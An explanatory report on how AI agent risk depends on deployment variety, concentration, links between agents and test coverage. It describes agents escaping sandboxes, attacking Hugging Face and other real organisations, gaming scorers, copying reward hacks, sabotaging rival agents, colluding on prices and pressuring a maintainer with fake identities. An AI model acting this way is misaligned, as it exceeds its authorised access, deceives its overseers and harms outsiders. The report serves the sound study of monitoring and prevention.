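Experience also improves safety less if it is spread over many different settings. Suppose agents take a million actions in a single setting with one fault that causes a failure about once in 10,000 actions. Developers will almost certainly find the fault and remove it after one failure. Suppose instead that agents take 1,000 actions in each of 1,000 settings, and each setting has its own fault of the same frequency. Developers will then find only about 95 of the faults, after one failure for each, and about 905 will remain.

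A tool's performance can change greatly in a new setting. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed far worse in hospitals than in validation. The tool was not an agent, but a hospital would be making the same mistake if it relied on validation results for an agent.

The defenders' best reply is that most settings are not entirely new. Agents in 1,000 companies may share a model, a browser and a payment tool, so a repair to any of these helps all the companies that use it. Companies can also reduce the variety by giving agents standard, constrained interfaces instead of the open web. The calculation above is therefore a worst case that applies only to faults specific to one setting.

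No one knows how many faults are of that kind, and agents are gaining far more experience in coding than in medicine or law. A hospital that adopts a model with a long, clean record in coding would still have reason to start by having it write drafts for a clinician to approve.

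## The view that a few deployments carry most of the risk

Some people think counting deployments is a misleading way to measure risk, because severe harm depends on a small number of very capable agents with wide permissions. A hospital agent that drafts letters counts the same as an agent that can change an AI company's research computers. Many of the very capable agents run inside AI companies, which test and use new models before release, often with some safeguards switched off.

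The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, moved towards this view after an incident in its own tests in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* described a "shift in the risk landscape", in which harm may now come from capable agents in internal research or other privileged settings, as well as from people who misuse public models.

### How one deployment in 10,000 can hold most of the harm

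The argument is about expected harm, the chance of a failure multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose there are a million deployments, and all but 100 do ordinary office work. The other 100 can reach systems that many people depend on, but their owners run them so carefully that they fail a tenth as often.

| | Ordinary deployments | Powerful deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 999,900 | 100 |
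| Chance of a failure each year | 10% | 1% |
| Harm from one failure | €1,000 | €1 billion |
| Expected harm per deployment | €100 | €10 million |
| Total expected harm | €100 million | €1 billion |

The powerful deployments make up 0.01% of the total but account for about 91% of the expected harm. Adding ten of them would increase expected harm as much as adding a million ordinary ones.

In general, if a share f of deployments each carry R times the expected harm of an ordinary one, their share of the total is

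fR / (fR + 1 − f).

When f is 0.01%, this share reaches half once R is about 10,000. In the table, R is 100,000. If the worst failures cost €10 million instead of €1 billion, R would be 1,000 and the powerful deployments would account for only 9% of the expected harm. Nobody has measured R for real agents, so the view depends on a judgement that severity varies enormously between deployments. That is easy to believe when comparing an agent that searches a catalogue with one that can break into other organisations' computers.

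The example also shows why a record of past failures could be misleading. The ordinary deployments would fail about 100,000 times a year, but if failures are independent, there is a 37% chance that none of the powerful deployments would fail in a given year. The records for such a year would contain only small losses.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest incident of summer 2026 began in a test of hacking ability at OpenAI. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. It describes how OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the test from 8 July. The company meant to keep each agent isolated in its own sandbox.

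The agents found flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software, and used the service to exchange messages and reach the internet. About 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, and OpenAI found that they downloaded four private code repositories.

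Many of these agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They were looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents had also misjudged how the scorer worked, so the attack did not improve their scores.

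Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and published the first public account on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system and reported access to some internal datasets and several credentials. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion the next day and disclosed the link on 21 July.

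OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents getting online without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to another run of the same test, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

During the main attack, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but also showed a general inclination to help other agents. The three investigators took no payment from OpenAI. They spent only six days there, focused on one week of activity, and did not examine OpenAI's planned fixes.

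OpenAI partly blames training that had reinforced cheating and the absence of its production safeguards. In a later evaluation, it found that ChatGPT's production software and instructions could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. This is OpenAI's own result on a single test, but it suggests that whether a deployment is internal or public can matter as much as the model.

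Of the summer's incidents, this attack best supports the view that a few deployments carry most of the risk. The model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no survey of products or downloads would have included it. The 700 attacking instances would also be fewer than one in 100,000 of the 79.4 million active agents IDC projected for 2026.

### Anthropic's four incidents

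Anthropic's incidents also came from hacking tests, but its models did not have to escape, because an error had left the supposedly closed tests online. Four different models went on to attack real organisations:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
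- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target with a similar name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped once it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

Anthropic found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed some transcripts, and the fourth incident, from January, went unnoticed until August, when the company found it while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

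Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models regularly referred to their surroundings as simulated. In September it withdrew that view, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

Part of the evidence came from tests in which Anthropic reran the models from points in the original transcripts with altered information. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the signs that the network was real became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to attack when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. The internal model that stopped may have done so by luck, since it continued in most of its reruns.

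Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

AISI gave its agents internet access so they could work as a capable human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. The agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network, and AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

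In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody was monitoring the exercise live, and the unsanctioned activity began three days before AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

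Even within this exercise, the dangerous actions were concentrated. Mythos 5 accounted for 35% of the runs but 17 of the 19 actions, most of which were part of a single sustained effort. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that no solution existed within the rules, which may have encouraged the behaviour. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed.

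In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the case in a simulation. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary, so the AISI researchers edited that summary before letting Mythos 5 continue. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 still attacked every time. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 attempts.

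With enough of these edits in place, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person when the researchers asked it directly. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked under conditions in which they gave that answer. Opus 5.5 was the exception, perhaps partly because it more often recognised that it was being tested. Newer models are not always safer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the OpenAI model attacked more often than two of its predecessors.

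### What the incidents show about variety

These incidents came from hacking tests at three organisations, with very capable models and reduced safeguards, and none depended on agents spreading to thousands of different workplaces. An inspector with one month could have done more to prevent them by checking a few test environments than by surveying a million purchasing agents.

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says the tests failed in different ways. OpenAI's agents found a way out, errors connected Anthropic's and Meta's agents to the internet, and AISI allowed access on purpose. Martin thinks the common failure was a lack of monitoring.

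The Anthropic cases also show how a mistaken description of an environment can cause harm, because a model wrongly told that its network is closed has a reason to disregard outsiders.

An ordinary business could make the same mistake. Suppose the purchasing company tells its agent that it is practising on a copy of the ordering system, but someone has connected the agent to the live system. The agent might place 500 practice orders with real money. The number and variety of deployments still matter because each new deployment gives people another chance to describe an environment wrongly, but the harm from any one mistake depends on what the agent can do in that environment.

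The evidence gives the concentration view only limited support, for two reasons. First, AI companies keep detailed transcripts and searched hundreds of millions of them, which few other businesses could do, so similar failures elsewhere may have gone unnoticed. Second, the known damage was modest compared with the billion-euro failures in the example. The incidents show that a few powerful agents can break into real organisations, but not that such agents have caused most of the harm from agents so far.

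Researchers also disagree about how much these cases reveal about agents doing other work. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that similar behaviour appeared at several developers despite strong incentives to prevent it. AISI (2026) says the question matters beyond testing, because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision.

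Mitchell's point fits Opus 4.7 fairly well, since the model treated a real company as part of its assigned exercise. The point fits the AISI replays less well, because Mythos 5 kept attacking after it had plenty of information showing that the maintainer was not a legitimate target.

### Small failures, new permissions and cheaper models

Critics of the concentration view have three main objections. The first is that small failures add up. If the ordinary failures in the example cost €10,000 each instead of €1,000, they would account for half of the expected harm. Advocates can reply that companies can refund or insure against many small losses, whereas a catastrophe may be permanent.

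That reply is useful for setting priorities about catastrophes, but the small losses still matter. Effective safeguards on powerful agents would also change the balance. If they cut the chance of a failure 100-fold, as OpenAI's production set-up did in its test, the powerful deployments' share of expected harm in the original example would fall from 91% to 9%, and most of the remaining harm would come from ordinary deployments.

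Second, a harmless-looking deployment can gain permissions. An administrator may add a payment tool to an agent that used to only read catalogues, or the agent may find access that nobody meant to give it. In the earliest attempt that OpenAI traced, during training on 8 May, an agent working on a spreadsheet task needed files from the internet but had no access, so it tried and failed to get online through the internal software service.

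Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database file left a note in the same service asking others to upload the file. The message board grew out of notes like this, and by 26 May agents had used information from it to reach the internet. The agents that rebuilt the board in July had trained during this period. A regulator who monitored only hacking tests would have missed how the problem began.

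Advocates can accept this point and identify the few dangerous deployments by model and access instead of by task. A list made that way would have included the spreadsheet agent from the start, because the agent ran in a frontier developer's training system and could reach a service that many other agents shared. This works less well for an ordinary company whose agent gains access gradually, because the list would need constant updating.

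The third objection is that capable models soon become cheap and widespread. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. If the number of powerful deployments in the example grew from 100 to 10,000, still out of a million, they would account for 99.9% of the expected harm. That is a larger share than before, which strengthens the claim about concentration. But nobody could inspect 10,000 deployments as closely as 100, and many would belong to organisations that a regulator had never heard of.

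Advocates reply that a capable model also needs access to do severe harm. A cheap model that can only draft letters is not a powerful deployment, and companies can keep it away from payment systems and administrator accounts. This argument is persuasive when applied to careful companies with important systems to protect. It is weaker when people run an open model without safeguards to attack others, because the agent can look for access by itself. Close attention to a few developers therefore delays severe harm more than it permanently prevents it.

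### What each side would have regulators watch

If a few deployments carry most of the risk, regulators should start with the developers of the most capable models and ask what their internal agents can access, which safeguards are turned off, and who can stop the agents while they are running. Regulators should also ask for proof that closed tests are really closed, because Anthropic believed a test was closed when it was not.

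Some organisations have already moved in this direction. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models in every evaluation and reinforcement learning run that uses tools. After the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work after adding live monitoring and tighter internet controls.

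METR also wants independent investigators to examine the causes of serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators would ask which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so this is practical for only a few cases.

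Critics want regulators to watch the wider population of agents too, including total losses from small failures, how quickly cheaper models catch up, and ordinary agents that gain the power to spend money or change important systems. Martin mainly asks who is responsible once businesses release agents into general use, and he wants a system of accountability for what those agents do.

The two sides could agree on rules that depend on an agent's permissions instead of its owner. A purchasing agent that gained administrator access to a payment network would come under stricter rules that day, even if the company running it had never built a model. To apply such a rule, somebody would have to notice the change in permissions.

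## The view that links between agents are the main danger

Two agents that are safe on their own can be dangerous together, for instance if one acts on the other's mistake. Some researchers therefore think risk depends less on the number of agents than on what they share and how they affect one another. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make this case at length in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* and warn that developers test AI systems in isolation, even though the systems will soon interact.

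Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure. Agents can fail to cooperate when they have the same goal (miscoordination) or different goals (conflict), or they can cooperate where they should compete, as in a market (collusion). Seven risk factors make such failures more likely: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that only the group has) and weak security between agents.

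Links can spread failure through three mechanisms:

- **Common causes:** many deployments depend on the same model, tool or data, so one fault makes them fail together.
- **Cascades:** one agent's output is another's input, so an error travels.
- **Imitation and coordination:** agents change their behaviour in response to what other agents do.

### A thousand deployments, ten failures a year

Suppose 1,000 deployments each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, about 10 deployments fail each year. Twenty or more fail in about one year in 300, and the chance of 100 or more failing in a year is below one in 10^60.

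Now suppose every failure comes from one shared cause, such as a faulty model update, which has a 1% chance of occurring each year. In 99 years out of 100 nothing fails, and in the remaining year all 1,000 deployments do. The average is still 10 failures a year, but the worst case is 100 times the average.

Real deployments probably fall somewhere in between. If n deployments each fail with probability p, and the correlation between any two is ρ, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

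√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

For the 1,000 deployments, this is about 3 with no correlation, 10 with a correlation of 0.01, and 32 with one of 0.1, so even a weak correlation matters when there are many deployments.

Past records might not reveal the link. If a shared cause occurs once in 1,000 years on average and all other failures are independent, a year without it has about nine failures instead of 10, a difference nobody could distinguish from luck.

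Failures that coincide are also more expensive to prepare for. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models the reserve an owner would need to cover recoverable losses at a 99% confidence level. A single agent needs $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, each needs only $153, because small losses for some agents offset large losses for others. If all 256 share a base model, each needs $782. These figures rest on the paper's modeling assumptions, not on recorded losses.

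### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Agents running the same model fail together much more often than they would by chance. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gave pairs of such agents a series of missions. One agent failed 39.4% of them and the other failed 37.2%. If the failures had been independent, both agents would have failed the same mission 14.6% of the time, but this happened 36.3% of the time. Some missions were probably harder for any agent, which would explain part of the overlap. Pairs using models from different vendors also failed together more often than by chance, but the link was weaker.

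A second opinion from the same model therefore adds little. If the errors of n agents have correlation ρ, the agents provide roughly n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent opinions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents on the same model in its forecasting experiments, so ten agents were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

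Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set (33% by chance) and 42% of the time on the second (13% by chance). Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

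Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because a good exam question has one especially tempting wrong answer that people would often choose too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) has a similar problem. It found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, but the errors of any sensible forecasters would be correlated to some degree, because they are all wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

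Programming tests avoid much of this difficulty. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues of twelve models and 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Taking a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent failures. Using different models therefore offers some protection, but an owner who assumes they fail independently will overestimate it.

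Agents can fail together even if their models have nothing in common. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that agents on different models will do so if they all rely on the same corrupted search index or faulty tool. For example, if three purchasing agents from three vendors read the same wrong stock figure, all three will approve the same unnecessary order.

Agents running on the same model also make similar choices, even when nothing is wrong with any of them, and this can overload the resources they share. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of a software project the same name. In another, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, and they sent requests up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.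 Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models.

### Errors that pass from agent to agent

Hammond and colleagues demonstrated a simple cascade with 100 news articles. They had GPT-3.5, an old model, rewrite each article repeatedly in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether the model could still answer factual questions from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The average loss was only about 6% per rewrite, which a check of any single rewrite could easily miss.

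An error can also spread from one agent to several others at once. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which one malicious image could compromise a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if the number of compromised agents doubled at each step, reaching a million would take 20 steps.

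A cascade dies out if each affected agent spreads the error to fewer than one other agent on average. At an average of 0.8, one error reaches about five agents in total, and at 0.95 it reaches about 20. Above one, it can keep spreading until few agents are left to reach. Repetition raises this average. According to *From Spark to Fire* (2026), an agent is more likely to adopt an error that several others repeat. If each of three agents independently has a 20% chance of passing on the error, the chance that at least one does is 49%.

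Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *From Local Errors to System Failures* that agents can also weaken or correct the errors they receive. They measured how individual agents respond to wrong input and used the measurements to predict which of six workflows would pass errors on. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual results, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method. Developers may therefore be able to find the weak points in a workflow before using it.

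An error that cascades between agents can persist even when people try to correct it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organise an event. Claude Sonnet could not find the list and created an empty file with a matching name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it over four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

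### How cheating spread between coding agents

The most extensive evidence on imitation comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed the design and analysis of each in advance.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular test inputs and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' earlier programs. An automatic check had labelled each of these programs "accepted" if it passed all the visible tests.

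When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this rise to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

The record then had a much larger effect. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway.

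Vaid offers two explanations. The "accepted" label may act as permission, which fits the finding that agents copied the same cheat much more often when it had this label. Agents may also learn from the record that a method works, which would explain why many copied rejected cheats. If the second explanation is right, companies should delete rejected cheats from the shared record rather than just label them, though Vaid did not test this.

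Vaid tested how far cheating spreads from one agent by building 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share that cheated after three rounds was only 12%. Links can therefore spread corrections as well as faults, but warnings work better before a cheat has been accepted. In a separate experiment with small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, and 82% did if the record already marked it as accepted.

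The cheating habit did not always last. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference between the two groups nearly disappeared. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

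These results show that imitation can be strong, but not how common it is. About 80% of the agents ran one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

That difference may not hold elsewhere. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) also found that cheating passes between coding agents, even from small open models to stronger closed ones. According to Vaid, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in those experiments.

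Ideas unrelated to a task seem to spread less easily. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a team of six a message they had refined over many trials to make other agents adopt an idea and pass it on. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all the spread. They call the risk "real but currently limited".

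### When agents fight or collude

Agents can also harm one another or outsiders by pursuing their own instructions, even without an example to imitate. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to one program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language, without telling it about the other copies. Copies of every model tested began to sabotage one another. Agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing work.

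With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Greater ability did not prevent the fighting, since the Mythos models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce.

Anthropic also placed three to eight agents in a simulated market with the same costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents given a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and those without one still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Each agent was doing what its owner had asked, so a seller who checked its own agent might find nothing wrong while customers paid too much.

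### One authority, several or none

The power to stop such failures depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues, who wrote their framework for Australia's industry department, distinguish three situations. The table applies them to the purchasing company.

| Who governs the agents | Example | Who can stop a spreading failure |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The purchasing agent sends orders to the company's own budget agent | The company, which can check every handoff and shut down both agents |
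| Several, under shared rules | The purchasing agent buys from suppliers' agents on a marketplace | The company for its own agent, and the marketplace for the whole, for instance by pausing trade |
| No common authority | The purchasing agent deals with unknown sellers' agents on the open web | Nobody for the whole, though the company can restrict its own agent and distrust what it reads |

Reid and colleagues recommend that agents within one organisation hand over work in fixed fields instead of free text, so that software can spot a missing delivery date. This is less reliable between organisations, because two companies may interpret a field such as "deadline" differently. Each company also holds only part of the records needed to find the cause of a failure.

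A company can move down the table without adding any agents. If it built a sales agent to talk to human customers and some customers start sending their own agents, the company is now dealing with agents it doesn't control and has never tested. This supports the claim that links between agents matter separately from the number of agents. However, people who worry mainly about new settings could reasonably count other agents as part of the setting and use the same example to support their view.

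### Whether variety helps

Variety helps most when it removes a shared cause of failure. Suppose the 1,000 deployments use four unrelated models instead of one, with 250 deployments on each, and every model has a 1% chance each year of a fault that stops all its deployments. The average is still 10 failures a year. The chance that all 1,000 fail together falls from 1% to one in 100 million, but the chance that at least 250 do rises from 1% to 3.9%. Variety therefore makes total failure much rarer but partial failure more common, which is a good trade-off if the economy can cope with losing a quarter of its agents but not all of them.

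Real models share errors, so the true benefit would be smaller. Variety may also mean using worse models. If half of the deployments moved to a model that failed 2% of the time, the average would rise from 10 failures a year to 15. A shared model also allows one repair to reach every deployment.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against condemning a shared algorithm by quick analogy with farming, where a single crop can fail all at once. They doubt that, in decisions such as hiring and lending, a shared algorithm makes someone more likely to be rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues' simulation shows why the question is hard. When 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that model ranked highest, around 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants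 at random. Using different models did not prevent applicants from being rejected everywhere, but some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job.

Agents that work in a thousand different workplaces still share the same faults if they all run the same model. The variety of settings can limit the damage, since a fault in how the model reads dates matters less to an agent that never books anything. But it also makes it harder to predict where a faulty update will do harm.

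When different agents meet, variety creates combinations that nobody has tested. Ten kinds of agent can form 45 pairs, and 100 kinds can form 4,950, before counting larger groups. Mixing models in one team may not prevent cascades either. The AI Village agents came from several companies, and the invented contact list still spread among them. Variety seems most useful between deployments that don't need to interact, such as the agents of competing hospitals, and riskier between agents that have to understand each other.

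### What has happened outside experiments

Reid and colleagues report, based on conversations with industry, that deliberate coordination between agents was rare in mid-2026, apart from coding agents that start helper agents for parts of a task. Customer service systems may pass a request from one agent to another, but often only one is active at a time.

*The CASE Framework* (2026) sorted 62 documented agent failures from 2023 to July 2026 and placed seven of them (11%) mainly in a category that includes failures between agents. This low number is only weak evidence that connected agents are safe, because it partly reflects how few connected systems existed. The Hugging Face attack, in which agents coordinated over an improvised message board, shows that links between agents can contribute to harming outsiders.

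Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is a larger natural test, with mixed results. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents which interacted directly did not become more alike. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that agents adopted the norms of particular communities. It also found that hostile posts led to more conflict in later replies, though agents rarely escalated disputes. Neither paper contradicts Vaid's result, since an agent chatting on a forum has much less reason to copy others than an agent given a task it can't pass honestly.

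Attackers have also tried to use such links. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempts on Moltbook within 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents, though this doesn't show how many succeeded. They also report that researchers traced more than 1.5 million Moltbook agents to only about 17,000 people, so treating each agent as a separate source of opinion would have badly overestimated the variety of opinion on the site.

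The best evidence of large effects comes from software simpler than AI agents. Algorithmic trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, which briefly erased about $1 trillion from the value of US shares. In Germany, Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose by roughly 36% in petrol markets with two or three competitors after they adopted pricing algorithms, which could not communicate with each other. Reid and colleagues expect language-model agents to bring feedback at this speed to markets where people still make most decisions, such as insurance and household energy.

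## Whether tests predict behaviour in new settings

Developers measure an agent's failure rate in tests, but the risk depends on its failure rate in real use. Some people worry that the two rates can differ widely in new settings. Others accept that they differ, but expect wide use to reveal the problems so that developers can fix them after release. How well tests predict real behaviour depends largely on coverage, which is how much of the range of real environments the tests include.

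### What a clean test record can prove

If an agent completes n test orders without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the agent fails on each order with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n orders is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). This chance drops to 5% when np is about 3, which is where the 95% confidence comes from. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.03%. The true rate may be far lower, but 10,000 tests can't show that.

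The rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Suppose 9,900 of the 10,000 test orders came from a tidy catalogue and only 100 from open marketplaces, but marketplaces make up 20% of real orders. The limit for marketplace orders is then 3/100, or 3%, compared with 0.03% for the whole test. An agent that failed on 3% of marketplace orders and never on catalogue orders would have an overall failure rate of 0.6%, twenty times the limit for the whole test. A company that places 3,000 orders a day could then have 18 bad orders a day when it expected at most one.

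In general, if setting i makes up a share wᵢ of real use and had nᵢ clean tests, the limit on the overall failure rate is the largest value of

3wᵢ / nᵢ.

If the mix of tests matches real use, this limit is again 3/n. In the example, marketplaces make up 20% of use but 1% of tests, so the limit for real use is twenty times the headline limit. Another 90,000 catalogue tests without a failure would lower the headline limit to 0.003% but leave the limit for real use at 0.6%. Adding 1,900 marketplace tests without a failure would instead lower the limit for real use to 0.03%.

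If nobody has tested an agent in a setting, tests in other settings put no upper limit on its failure rate there. An agent that does 1% of its work in an untested setting could fail 1% of the time overall, however many tests it passed elsewhere. This is the worst case, because few agents fail at everything in a new setting. Developers reasonably assume that a new setting will resemble the old ones to some degree, but the rule of three can't be used to estimate how much.

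### Replaying real conversations

Developers can improve coverage by taking their tests from real use. OpenAI's deployment simulation, which the company published in June 2026, does this in five steps:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model and cuts each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed.
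4. For each listed kind, an AI grader with fixed instructions counts how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader counts the same misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model.

Most safety tests don't include this last step, because they never produce a number that anyone can later check. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this check in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They covered four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about tool use.

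When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, did so in 7 (54%). The gap is less reliable than the percentages suggest because there were only 13 cases. Three of the usual test's six misses involved extremist content, where no model failed on any of its prompts, so the test couldn't predict any change.

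On average, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates no better than simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although it was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. It was clearly better for lying about tools, which the previous model did in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 207. For fabricated facts, it forecast a fall from 268 to 127, but the rate rose to 322.

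Williams and colleagues attribute this partly to the similarity between the two models, since a forecast of no change is hard to beat when little changes. The simulation was closer than that forecast in eight of the 11 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but a developer can't know before release which categories those will be. The simulation's main advantage is that it can predict an increase, which a forecast of no change can't.

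### Why one forecast was 21 times too low

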